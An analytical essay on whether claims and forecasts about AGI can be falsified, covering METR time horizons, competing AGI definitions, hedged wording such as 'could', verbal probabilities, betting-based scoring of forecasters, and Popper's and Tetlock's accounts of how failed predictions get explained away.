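"The model can do X" means that it does X under some combination of prompt, tools, settings and number of attempts. No series of failures can refute this, since there is always another combination to try. When someone says that a model can do a task it has just failed, the claim can't be falsified until they specify which set-ups count and how many attempts they will allow.

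Unless an indicator specifies in advance what counts as part of the system, anyone who dislikes a success can explain it away by changing the definition. *AGI is not a milestone* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that is superhuman at chess because it downloads and runs a chess engine. People could disagree about whether the model or the engine is playing superhuman chess. A similar question came up when ARC Prize tested Astra in a harness where it could write and run code. In one maze game, Astra wrote programs to find routes and handle combat and moving guards. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had no way to run code.

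Choosing the set-up after seeing the scores also makes a pass more likely. OpenAI's launch page reports the highest evaluation score that a model reached at any effort setting. This hardly matters for Astra with the Provider Adapter, where the six scores are within about three points of each other, but with the Standard harness the best and worst scores differ by 45 points.

### How long a task AI can do

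METR's time horizon, a widely used measure of progress, also depends on choices about procedure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. For the best models of March 2025, it was around 50 minutes.

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the steps. METR times people on a set of tasks, records which tasks a model completes, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also reads off an 80% horizon from the same curve. In symbols, if h is the 50% horizon and k is the steepness of the curve, a model's odds of completing a task of length t are

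p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^k.

An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/k), where h is the 50% horizon and k is the steepness. If an invented Model A has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a steepness of 1, and an invented Model B has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and a steepness of 2, then A has the longer 50% horizon but B has the longer 80% horizon, at 5 hours to A's 4.

| Success rate required | Model A | Model B |
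|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours | 5 hours |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 1 hour |

Model A looks well ahead at a 50% success rate and is behind at 80%. If a day is eight hours, an indicator such as "AI can do a full day's work" is true of both models at 50% and false of both at 80%. All of these readings are valid, and the success rate that matters depends on the use. A model that succeeds half the time may be very useful to a mathematician who can check every answer, while someone running a payroll would want far better than 99%.

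A score also depends on which tasks are used. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was using in August 2026. In November it reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. An indicator with a threshold of 20 hours would therefore have had no reliable answer in August and would have been met in November, partly because METR had changed the tasks. *How to game the METR plot* makes a related complaint about 2025, when the best models' horizons were between one and four hours. Only 14 tasks had an estimated length in that range, so each one made up 7% of the evidence there.

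When a definition covers many abilities, someone also has to decide how to combine the scores. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, adapts tests of human intelligence to ten cognitive domains and gives GPT-4 a total of 27% and GPT-5 a total of 57%. A Google DeepMind framework of March 2026 also has ten faculties but suggests that AGI should at least match the median person in every one, as Kahn explains. If the ten domains carry equal weight, a system that does everything as well as people do except form long-term memories, where it scores zero, would total 90%, which sounds close to AGI. Under DeepMind's rule the same system would fail, and how far it is from AGI would depend on how hard it is to add long-term memory.

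### Whether any definition could work

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the problem goes deeper than poor wording. In a 2025 essay, written when people were arguing about whether OpenAI's o3 was AGI, they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had an obvious milestone, because an explosion leaves no doubt that the weapon works and because the bomb's use immediately affected the war and world politics. They expect AGI to have no such unmistakable demonstration and no such immediate effects.

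They sort definitions into three types and find a fatal flaw in each:

- Definitions by impact, such as the charter's phrase, describe the state of the world rather than the AI system. Whether AI outperforms medical researchers depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people, so testing for this in a laboratory is a category error. The answer becomes known only after AI has spread through the economy, which they expect to take decades.
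- Definitions by internals ask whether a system really understands, reasons and learns as people do. Nobody can observe this directly, and developers keep building systems that pass the behavioural stand-ins, such as the Turing test, without having the qualities that the tests were meant to detect.
- Definitions by behaviour rely on benchmarks. Developers then improve the scores without necessarily making the systems useful outside the test.

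They conclude that people can only judge in retrospect whether a system was AGI, and that a company's declaration should not change what businesses or governments do.

These objections apply to different parts of an indicator. If AGI is defined by its impact, the claim that it has arrived is testable, since economists could one day measure how much paid work AI does better than people, but the result would come too late to warn anyone. A benchmark gives its result at once, but the inference from the score to effects in the world is weak. Only a definition based on a system's internal workings lacks an agreed observable. The argument therefore gives good reason to doubt that any one definition can be both checkable on the day a system is released and informative about what will follow. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants an early warning, but it doesn't make every claim about AGI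 untestable.

A retrospective judgement may also be possible sooner than they suppose. Halperin told Roytburg to look for AGI in real interest rates, the return on bonds after inflation, because they should rise when investors expect faster growth. His rule of thumb is that real rates rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of growth. On that rule, the growth of 10% or more that some AI executives talk about would bring real rates to around 10%. Real rates had risen by three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, and Astra added little. Bond prices can provide evidence years before AI has spread through the economy, but they are a proxy based on investors' expectations, which may be wrong.

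The bomb is also an unusually demanding comparison, because few large changes begin with a single obvious event. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves treat the Industrial Revolution as real and momentous, although it consisted of decades of growth that averaged below 3% a year and nobody can name the day it began. AGI could likewise be a real change without any one day on which a declaration of its arrival would be clearly true.

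Their own claim about decades is falsifiable, because it would be false if AI came to do most paid work better than people within five years of some system's release. Their claim that AGI will have no "immediate" impact is harder to test, because they don't define "immediate". Share prices were a weak test of it in September 2026, when Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the first trading day after Huang's post while those of CoreWeave, a data-centre company that depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%. Luria attributed CoreWeave's gain to Astra's quality, which fits the view that the declaration itself changed little.

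### The Bay Area from Los Angeles

Growing dispute about what AGI means doesn't show that the term was empty, as an analogy by the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving suggests. "The Bay Area" is a clear destination when seen from Los Angeles, and becomes vague only as travelers arrive and can argue about which suburbs count. Similarly, people may be arguing about AGI now because AI has come close enough for the boundary to matter.

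Brockman's account of OpenAI's experience fits the analogy. He told Stratechery that the founders expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". A vague term can still be good enough for planning, just as a driver in Los Angeles can head north without knowing the boundary of the last suburb.

It works, however, only if AGI is vague rather than ambiguous. Suppose one passenger wants to go to San Francisco and another to Sacramento. Both are content to drive north for several hours, and they discover their disagreement only when the roads divide. The definitions of AGI look at least partly like this. They include a system that earns $100 billion, a system that learns as efficiently as a person and a system that can attempt any task put into words, and progress towards one need not bring the others. Narayanan and Kapoor guess that people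 in the dispute over o3 were similarly thinking about different areas of work.

A dispute is about as likely if AI is close to a vague boundary as if people have meant different things all along, so its existence is weak evidence for either account. How the dispute develops is better evidence. If the term AGI is only vague, the argument should die down as systems improve, just as passengers stop arguing once they are in the middle of San Francisco. If it is ambiguous, verdicts should stay split according to the definition people use, with one group satisfied for years while another still waits. They were split this way in September 2026. Agüera y Arcas had dated AGI to the early language models, while Joscha Bach, another pioneer of the field, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn much better from much less reading. This favours ambiguity, though not decisively, because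 a far more capable system might still satisfy them both.

Irving's analogy also doesn't support the reverse inference, that AGI must be near because people are arguing about it. Anyone who took each such argument as a sign that AGI had arrived would have announced it three times. Microsoft researchers set off one argument in March 2023 by calling GPT-4 an early and incomplete version of AGI, and o3 and Astra set off others in 2025 and 2026.

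How much a vague term matters in a forecast with a deadline depends on what AI can do when the deadline comes. The sceptic who all but ruled out AGI before the end of 2032 will clearly be wrong if systems by then do everything that people do, but right if progress stops well short of that. Both sides can claim to have won only if AI ends up between those two points, where people disagree about whether it counts as AGI.

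## Hedges written into a prediction

A forecast can have a date, a threshold and a measuring procedure and still exclude no outcome if its author hedges it. For example, "AI could double unemployment in the United States by the end of 2030" is about a figure that the government publishes every month, but the word "could" makes the forecast compatible with any value of that figure. The forecaster can take credit if unemployment doubles, and can point out that they only said "could" if it falls. Unlike an excuse made after a prediction fails, this kind of hedge is part of the prediction from the start.

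| Hedge | Example | Outcome it still excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility word | "Unemployment could double by 2030" | None, unless doubling was impossible all along |
| Verbal probability | "Unemployment will probably double by 2030" | None in a single case |
| "If trends continue" | "If AI keeps improving at this rate, unemployment will double by 2030" | AI improves at this rate until 2030 and unemployment doesn't double |
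| "Other things equal" | "Other things equal, better AI raises unemployment" | AI improves, nothing else changes, and unemployment doesn't rise |
| "Unless we act" | "Unemployment will double by 2030 unless we act" | Nobody acts and unemployment doesn't double |

### "Could", "may" and "might"

The word "possible" tells a reader little because it covers everything between certainty and impossibility. The CIA analyst Sherman Kent illustrated this in *Words of Estimative Probability* with a race of ten horses, in which it is possible for any of them to win, even the one with three legs. "Could" has the same problem in predictions about AI. A believer may say that "AI could escape human control within ten years", and a sceptic that "AI progress could stall within ten years". These claims are compatible with each other, and almost nothing that happens would show either to be wrong.

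Kent still wanted to keep "possible" for cases where an analyst knows that an event would matter greatly but has no basis for estimating its odds, because the word can prompt readers to make contingency plans. He insisted on using it without a modifier, since phrases like "serious possibility" imply odds without giving them. This is a reasonable defence of "could" in a warning, but a forecaster who uses the word this way can't later claim credit for accuracy.

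"Could" can also describe an ability, which made Huang's claim about a billion-dollar company ambiguous. Kent's example is "the Soviets could develop" a certain radar, meaning they had the capability, even if there was no evidence they were using it.

Many readers take "may", "might", "could" and "possibly" to mean roughly an even chance. In the 1960s, David Wark surveyed 240 American intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers for *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*. The analysts most often translated these words as 50%. A writer who uses "could" may therefore lead readers to assume a 50% chance, although nobody can hold the writer to that number.

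### What readers understand by "likely"

In March 1951, an American intelligence estimate described an attack on Yugoslavia that year as "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had approved the wording, what odds it meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. No attack came, but that couldn't show any of them to be wrong, because the sentence they had all agreed to gave no odds.

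Kent and a colleague responded with a chart that gave five phrases a numerical meaning:

| Phrase | Probability | Give or take |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points |

Some of his colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought the chart gave language a false precision, and he gave up trying to impose it. Wark's survey suggests the chart would have worked better for some phrases than for others. For "probably", the most frequent answer was 75%, and 90% of analysts answered within ten percentage points of it. For "serious possibility", the most frequent answer was 60%, and only 49% of analysts came that close.

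Later experiments found that a separate chart helps readers much less than printing the numbers beside the words. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant by words such as "likely". Readers who saw only the words gave ranges that overlapped the official ones by 32% on average. A link to the official table raised the overlap only to 39%, and fewer than half of the people who had the link opened it. Printing the numbers in brackets beside the words raised it to 66%. Wintle and colleagues also cite a study of climate reports in which readers took "likely" to mean 54% on average, although the reports' official scale puts it above 66%.

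The gap can be much larger for rare events. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of 24 studies, found that people took "rare" to mean a 10% risk on average. On European medicine labels, a rare side effect is one that affects fewer than one patient in a thousand.

Words also steer readers towards a decision. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) describes an experiment about a new migraine treatment. Nearly all participants recommended trying it when they read that there was "some possibility" it would help, but only a third did when they read that this was "quite uncertain". People take both phrases to mean a probability of 30–35%. Someone who warns of "some possibility" of an AI disaster and someone who calls it "quite uncertain" may therefore agree on the odds but steer readers towards opposite decisions.

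Forecasters can have good reasons to use words instead of numbers. Teigen points out that hedges can be polite and modest, and that a number may look more exact than the evidence allows. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, reply that a writer who means anything from one in ten to seven in ten should say so. They also suspect that intelligence agencies prefer estimates nobody can score, because they get blamed for both misses and false alarms.

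### Predictions with an "if"

A forecast that begins "if trends continue" can't be proved wrong when the trend breaks. The forecaster therefore has to name the trend and specify how far it can stray before it counts as broken. Even then, some of these forecasts can't be wrong, because the conclusion only restates the condition. Suppose AI can do tasks that take a person one hour, and this length doubles every year. "If the trend continues, AI will do eight-hour tasks in three years" is then just arithmetic. The forecaster hasn't claimed that the trend will continue, which is the part that could turn out to be false.

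A prediction hedged with "other things equal" is easier to test in an experiment than against historical events. Researchers can give an AI tool to a randomly chosen half of a large group of programmers, so that other differences between the two halves tend to average out. Nobody can run such an experiment on the world economy, where other things are always changing too.

Forecasters often combine a condition with a possibility word. Tetlock and Mellers made up a typical example, in which China "might eventually" split into regional fiefdoms, but only if its leaders fail to manage several trade-offs "deftly" and global growth stalls for a long time. If China stays whole, the prediction isn't contradicted, because a split only "might" happen. A split during a global boom would contradict it, but a split during a slump would not, because people would take the split itself as proof that the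 leaders had not been deft.

Kent admitted that analysts add such conditions when they can't make an estimate, and he saw this as an attempt to stay honest. But he noted that they then don't estimate how likely the conditions are. A forecaster who gives the condition a 30% chance, and the event an 80% chance if the condition holds, has given the event at least a 24% chance overall (0.30 × 0.80), whether or not the condition is later met.

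### Why a 10% forecast survives both outcomes

A numerical probability makes clear what the forecaster meant, but a single outcome still can't refute it. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance expects it not to happen, and if it does, they can point out that such things happen one time in ten. Tetlock and Mellers observe that only a forecaster who says 0% or 100% can be strictly wrong about a single case.

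Popper admitted that probability statements are not strictly falsifiable, and proposed a rule that scientists should never explain a repeatable effect as a series of accidents. If a supposedly fair coin lands heads nine times out of ten whenever anyone tests it, scientists should reject the claim that it is fair. The rule is little help with a forecast about a single event, which nobody can repeat.

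Cournot's principle, an older rule that does apply to single events, is that an event of very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen. Shafer and Vovk (2006), in *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, trace it through two centuries of mathematics. Antoine Augustin Cournot argued in 1843 that probability theory can be applied to the world only by treating such events as impossible.

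The words "in advance" matter because improbable events happen all the time. As Glenn Shafer notes, one of the tickets in a lottery will win. We have reason to suspect fraud if someone names the winning ticket before the draw, but pointing out afterwards how unlikely that ticket was to win proves nothing.

Mathematicians have disagreed about how small a probability must be before it can be ignored. The Comte de Buffon, an eighteenth-century naturalist, ignored a chance of 1 in 10,000. In 1939, Émile Borel set the limit at one in a million for human affairs. A 10% forecast is far above both limits, and even the 0.1% chance that the sceptic gave AGI before the end of 2032 is ten times Buffon's limit. However, a series of forecasts can reach these limits. If a forecaster gives each of several independent events a 10% chance, the probability that all of them happen is 1 in 10,000 for four events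 and one in a million for six.

### Testing a series of forecasts

A series can also decide between two forecasters long before anything so improbable happens. Suppose Ana gives each of five events a 10% chance and Ben gives each a 50% chance. When an event doesn't happen, Ana had given that outcome 90% and Ben had given it 50%, so the result favours Ana by 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8 to 1. If the events are independent, the ratios multiply. Five non-events favour her by

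1.8 × 1.8 × 1.8 × 1.8 × 1.8 ≈ 19 to 1.

An event that does happen favours Ben by 0.5 / 0.1, or 5 to 1. Over ten questions, Ana can afford two such events but not three:

| Events that happen, out of ten | What the record favours |
|---|---|
| 0 | Ana, by 357 to 1 |
| 1 | Ana, by 40 to 1 |
| 2 | Ana, by 4.4 to 1 |
| 3 | Ben, by 2 to 1 |
| 4 | Ben, by 18 to 1 |

Shafer's *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) interprets such ratios as winnings. Ben's 50% amounts to an offer to bet at even money. Ana starts with $1 and stakes 80 cents on the first event not happening. She then has $1.80 if she is right and 20 cents if she is wrong. If she stakes 80% of her money each time, her dollar grows to about $19 after five events in a row fail to happen. The paper shows that a betting score of this kind is a likelihood ratio.

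Vladimir Vovk's *Comment on Glenn Shafer's "Testing by betting"* (2020) gives a rule of thumb for judging whether 19 is a lot. It treats a score of 10 as roughly equivalent to a p-value of 1%, which statisticians usually consider strong evidence against a hypothesis. But Ana's score is evidence only against Ben's forecasts. It doesn't show that 10% was the right number, and a third forecaster who had said 1% each time would now be slightly ahead of her.

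This kind of test needs many questions to separate forecasters whose probabilities are close. If Ben had said 20%, each non-event would favour Ana by only 1.125 to 1, and she would need 25 in a row to reach 19 to 1. Even if 10% were exactly right, she would expect two or three events in 25 questions, which would break the run.

Both forecasters also have to commit to the questions and their answers in advance, or they could keep only the ones that turned out well. Tetlock and Mellers suggest wording each question so clearly that a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it meant.

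Finally, the outcomes must not all depend on one cause. Suppose the five questions ask whether each of five companies will release a certain kind of model this year, and all five buy their chips from one factory. If the factory burns down, none of them will release such a model, but those five outcomes are close to a single piece of evidence, worth little more than 1.8 to 1.

*Falsifiability*, a 2011 economics paper by Wojciech Olszewski and Alvaro Sandroni, models a tester who pays a possible expert according to how well a theory fits the data. They prove that if experts act strategically, demanding a falsifiable theory does not help separate those who know something from those who don't. *Redeeming Falsifiability?* (2023) replies that the demand does help if real experts can gather more information. Asking for refutable forecasts may therefore not be enough to expose a bluffer, though it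 still gives other people a record to compare.

### Warnings that may prevent what they warn of

A prediction such as "There will be a disaster unless we act" has a problem that adding numbers cannot solve. If people act and no disaster follows, either the danger was unreal or the response worked. Tetlock and Mellers illustrate this kind of self-negating prophecy with the attacks of 11 September 2001. If an intelligence agency had had information it could act on, it would have prevented the attacks, and the warning might then have looked like a false alarm.

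Suppose a real danger has a 60% chance of causing a disaster in a given year if nobody responds, and a 6% chance if people do. With a response, the probability of a year without a disaster is 94% if the danger is real and 100% if it isn't, so such a year is almost no evidence either way. Without a response, the probabilities are 40% and 100%. A year without a disaster is then 2.5 times as likely if the danger isn't real, so the useful evidence comes from places where people didn't respond.

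The year 2000 computer bug arose because many programs stored only the last two digits of the year and would read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and few serious failures occurred on 1 January 2000. Critics of the spending pointed out that Italy, Russia and South Korea had spent far less than the United States and had no more trouble. They also noted that about 1.5 million small American businesses had made no repairs, yet the federal agency that supports small businesses received only about 40 calls about computer problems on the first working day of the year, which was close to normal.

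Defenders of the repairs replied that these groups were imperfect controls, because they used software that its makers had already corrected and many of them relied less on old computer systems. Engineers had also set the clocks forward on test machines and watched unrepaired programs fail. The comparison is strong evidence against the prediction that unprepared countries would come to a standstill, but much weaker evidence about the largest banks, because none of them left its old systems alone.

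A warning is testable only if it specifies which action counts, who has to take it and by when, and what should happen where nobody takes it. "Payroll programs that still use two-digit years will miscalculate pay in January 2000" meets this standard. Anyone could check an unrepaired program in January, or test it a year earlier by setting its clock forward. "Computers will fail unless we take the problem seriously" doesn't meet it, because any amount of effort could be called too little if computers failed and enough if they didn't.

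### A warning about jobs

In May 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. This warning is more specific than most because it gives a threshold of 10% for the unemployment rate, which the US government publishes monthly, and a period that ends in May 2030.

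The word "could" makes Amodei's prediction hard to falsify. If unemployment is 4% in May 2030, he will not have been wrong, although many readers probably took "could" to mean roughly an even chance. A single outcome wouldn't refute a 50% forecast either, but people could score it alongside other forecasts.

Even if "will" replaced "could", people could still dispute whether the prediction had come true. Unemployment in the United States passed 14% in April 2020 because of the pandemic, so a rise above 10% would not by itself show that AI was the cause. Counting the lost jobs would require a list of entry-level white-collar jobs and a rule for counting new jobs that replace old ones.

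Amodei also said that he was speaking out so that governments and companies would prepare. If they do and the jobs survive, his supporters can credit the preparation, and his critics can say that the jobs were never in danger. Comparing countries or industries that prepared with others that didn't would help show who was right, but only if someone specified beforehand what counts as preparing. Retraining and new taxes might soften the effects of unemployment without saving any jobs, in which case they couldn't explain why the losses never came.

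## Conditions that can always be called unmet

Amodei included "could" in his warning from the start, but a forecaster who wrote no hedge can still add one after seeing the result, by saying that the forecast depended on a condition that didn't hold. Similarly, someone can dismiss a machine's success by saying that the test counted only if the machine passed it in the right way. Such replies are sometimes correct, but they make a claim unfalsifiable when its author would have had a similar reply for any result.

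### Popper's four stratagems

Popper met this problem in conventionalism, a philosophy that treats the laws of nature as human conventions, which no experiment can refute. He lists four main "stratagems" for saving a theory from unwelcome evidence, and proposes a rule against each, in the chapter *Falsifiability* of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. The AI examples in this table are invented.

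| Stratagem | AI example | Popper's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Add an auxiliary assumption | "The model failed only because the prompt was poor" | The addition must make the theory rule out more than before |
| Change a definition | "It passed, but a system that needs notes isn't really reasoning" | Treat the changed theory as a new one and test it again |
| Doubt the experimenter | "Someone must have leaked the answers" | Accept a repeatable result unless another experiment contradicts it |
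| Doubt the theorist | "Anyone who understood these models would see that the next one will manage it" | Ignore appeals to proofs that nobody has produced yet |

Popper did not object to all auxiliary assumptions. He approved of Wolfgang Pauli's exclusion principle, that no two electrons in an atom can be in the same state, because it ruled out arrangements that atomic theory had allowed before. His example of a bad addition was George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz's proposal that moving objects shrink slightly in the direction of motion, which they made after an experiment failed to detect the Earth's movement through the ether. Popper thought the proposal had no testable consequences. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum later pointed out that it did, and Popper conceded the mistake, so even a careful critic can be too quick to call an added assumption untestable. The excuse about the poor prompt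 becomes acceptable once the person making it supplies a better prompt and states what score it should produce.

Popper also allows useful changes of definition, provided people re-examine the theory "as if it were new", but he forbids changing the use of a word without announcing it. One writer on an AI forum openly acknowledged this temptation. The writer believed that a truly general AI would rapidly make itself far more capable. Another user asked what would show that a system that seemed general, but did not improve itself in this way, was not truly general. The writer suggested an unfamiliar board game about as complex as chess, which a system that was not truly general would play worse than an average beginner. But the writer doubted that any such test would be convincing, because people would first have to agree on how complex and how unfamiliar the game must be. The belief still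 had one potential falsifier, an AI that could invent a whole new scientific field but did not rapidly improve itself. By the writer's own account that bar is far too high, so evidence against the belief would come very late.

Doubt about an experimenter can be reasonable, and Popper thought physicists were sometimes right to doubt reports of occult phenomena, but such doubt needs some support. A reader commenting on *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) found it "interesting" that ARC Prize had twice been on hand to praise OpenAI on launch day. The reader made this insinuation without identifying any error in the scores, although ARC Prize publishes its testing code, so a doubter could look for one. Marcus complained that enthusiasts had received early access to Astra and sceptics had not, which is a better objection because it supports waiting for more tests. He called his own assessment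 very tentative for a related reason.

Popper illustrated doubting the theorist with the philosopher Hugo Dingler, who believed that someone would one day derive the theory of electricity from Newton's theory of gravitation. A follower could dismiss anyone who disagreed as not clever enough to see how. In arguments about AI, people more often attack a speaker's motives than their intelligence. TechSpot (2026) wrote that Jensen Huang's declarations of AGI made him sound as if he was just trying to sell more chips. That motive would not change what Astra can do.

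### The invisible gardener

Popper's rules deal with one rescue at a time. In *Theology and Falsification* (1950), the philosopher Antony Flew described what happens when rescues accumulate, using a parable adapted from John Wisdom. Two explorers find a clearing in the jungle where flowers grow among weeds. One says a gardener must tend it, and the other disagrees. They keep watch and see nobody, so the believer suggests the gardener is invisible. They put up an electrified fence and patrol it with bloodhounds, but nothing shakes the wire and the dogs never bark. The believer now says the gardener is also intangible, odourless and immune to electric shocks. The sceptic asks how such a gardener differs from an imaginary one, or from no gardener at all.

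Flew called this "death by a thousand qualifications". The early qualifications in the parable left the believer's claim testable, because an invisible gardener could still have set off the fence or left a scent. The claim became empty only once the believer had ruled out every trace a gardener could leave.

OpenAI's use of "AGI" has lost content in a similar way. The charter's definition at least ruled some systems out. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes The New Stack's report on Greg Brockman's Astra briefing. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in the company's contract with Microsoft, and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". If AGI is a spiritual concept, no test result could contradict a claim that it has arrived.

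A sceptic can narrow a claim in the same way. "Computers can't reason" might become "computers can't reason about anything unfamiliar", and then "computers can't reason about anything unfamiliar without keeping notes". A machine's performance could disprove any of these three claims, but not "computers can't really reason, whatever they do".

### How experts explained failed forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how real forecasters respond to failure in *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998). He collected five-year forecasts from 38 specialists on the Soviet Union, 26 on South Africa and 29 on Canada, and interviewed the specialists again once the five years were over. Those whose forecasts had failed relied on four defences:

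- The background conditions failed. The forecast described what would follow in certain circumstances, and those circumstances never came about.
- It almost happened. Some specialists had predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would become more authoritarian. They pointed out that hardliners had attempted a coup in 1991 and argued that it nearly succeeded. Anyone who had expected Canada to break up could point to Quebec's referendum of 1995, in which 49.4% voted for sovereignty.
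- It is only late. The predicted outcome is still on its way.
- Politics is unpredictable. Nobody could have foreseen what happened, so nobody should blame the forecaster.

People who forecast AI can use all four. In March 2025, for example, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by September of that year. This had not happened across the industry by then, and since the deadline was part of the prediction, the prediction failed. A defender can still say that it was only a little early, and AI's share of the code has indeed kept growing.

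In the first of two studies in his paper, Tetlock presented experts with claims that small changes to the past would have led to outcomes that undermined their favourite theories. One claim was that Germany would have won the Battle of Britain if Hermann Göring had kept bombing British airfields and radar stations. Experts whose theories made Hitler's defeat inevitable tended to reject such claims. They usually accepted that the small change could have happened, but argued that other forces would soon have brought history back to its course.

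Study 2 examined the failed forecasts. The experts readily agreed that history had almost gone differently when this meant their predictions had almost come true. Most of those who had been wrong did not seriously revise their beliefs.

The pattern was strongest among experts with a high need for closure and simplicity. Tetlock measured this with an eight-item questionnaire, which included statements such as "I usually make important decisions quickly and confidently", and an open question about whether the twentieth century had to be so violent. Answers that named only causes pushing in one direction scored low. In another paper, from 1999, he found that experts used more defences the more confident they had been at the start. Among experts who had been wrong, those who defended themselves strongly tended to keep their original confidence, while those who did not defend themselves lowered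 theirs.

Tetlock warned against treating every defence as bias, since any of them might be correct in a particular case. He also couldn't tell from his data whether people with a high or a low need for closure were closer to the truth. The evidence of bias is the selective use of near misses. An expert who thinks better of a wrong forecast because a failed coup nearly made it right should also think worse of a correct forecast that was nearly wrong.

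### What a failed condition is worth

The claim that conditions failed is a strong defence if someone has checked it. Suppose an expert's theory has a 50% chance of being right, and the background conditions have a 70% chance of holding whether or not the theory is right. A predicted event has an 80% chance of happening if the theory is right and the conditions hold, and a 10% chance otherwise.

The event doesn't happen. The probability of this was 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41 if the theory is right, and 0.9 if it is wrong. Bayes' rule gives

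P(theory right | no event) = (0.5 × 0.41) / (0.5 × 0.41 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31.

An investigation into the conditions would then move this figure up or down:

| What people know about the conditions | Probability that the theory is right |
|---|---|
| Nobody has checked | 31% |
| They failed | 50% |
| They held | 18% |

If the conditions failed, the missing event is not evidence about the theory, and the expert can go back to 50%. An expert who claims that they failed without checking returns to 50% without risking a drop to 18%. The missing event is itself some evidence that the conditions failed, but the 31% already allows for that. Further support for the claim has to come from other evidence, such as a record of what governments or companies did.

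### "Not real understanding"

When a machine passes a test that sceptics expected it to fail, they usually reply that it passed without really understanding anything. This reply often confuses an occurrence claim, that AI won't pass the test, with an inference claim, that a system that passed would have general intelligence. Sceptics may withdraw the inference claim, but the pass still refutes the occurrence claim.

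In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make two objections, and only the first is testable as stated. The first is that people who announce AGI confuse high scores on benchmarks, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. Anyone can test flexibility by giving a model ordinary jobs that no benchmark contains, and good performance would count against the objection. The second is that statistical approximation is not general intelligence. Unless they name something that a system with general intelligence could do and a very good approximator could not, even perfect performance at every task would not count against this objection.

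Marcus made a testable prediction on the day Astra came out. He suspected that it would have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world and do best where someone can verify the answer. His post gives no number or date, but a year of reliable open-ended work by Astra would clearly count against his prediction.

Marcus also claimed vindication. He had campaigned for nearly a decade for AI that builds symbolic models of the world, which represent things and rules explicitly. ARC Prize found that Astra did something like this when it played unfamiliar games, writing compact notes about where objects were and how they moved. This tested the claim that AI needs symbolic models, because Astra could have mastered the games without any sign of them. It is less clear what Astra's success means for the stronger claim that neural networks can't develop such models without a separate symbolic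 component. Marcus acknowledged that outsiders know little about how the system works, so his vindication is only partial for now.

Even if a sceptic has a fair reply to each passed test, the evidence against the sceptic's view grows with each pass. Suppose a sceptic is 90% sure that current methods will never produce AGI. Suppose also that each of three independent tests has a 10% chance of being passed if the sceptic is right and a 50% chance if the sceptic is wrong. Each pass is then five times as probable if the sceptic is wrong.

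| Tests passed | Probability of the sceptic's view |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 7% |

A sceptic who calls each test a poor measure of intelligence and returns to 90% confidence ignores this record. They could avoid losing confidence after a pass by saying in advance that a pass would be about equally likely under both views, but then a failure wouldn't have supported them either.

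### Success by a weaker standard

People who announce AGI can make the opposite move and lower the standard until an existing system meets it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It sorts definitions of AGI by what they measure and finds that the claim succeeds only under those based on task performance. The claim fails under definitions based on stages of capability, on the full range of human mental abilities, or on how efficiently a system learns new skills. The answer is unclear under economic definitions without evidence that AI is replacing labour.

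The claim sounds stronger than it is because it combines parts of two standards. "A well-educated adult" suggests the demanding definition in *A Definition of AGI*, which requires a system to match such a person across ten areas of cognition, but "many tasks" allows the system to skip the areas where it is weak. A single author chose and scored the definitions, and the sources date from 2024 and 2025, so these results don't show how Astra would fare.

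Huang gave different grounds for his two declarations that AGI had arrived. In the spring of 2026, according to TechSpot, he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, and in September he cited Astra. If AGI had already arrived in the spring, Astra can't have brought it. Huang may have raised his standard in between, but then his first declaration was wrong by the new standard, and he didn't withdraw it.

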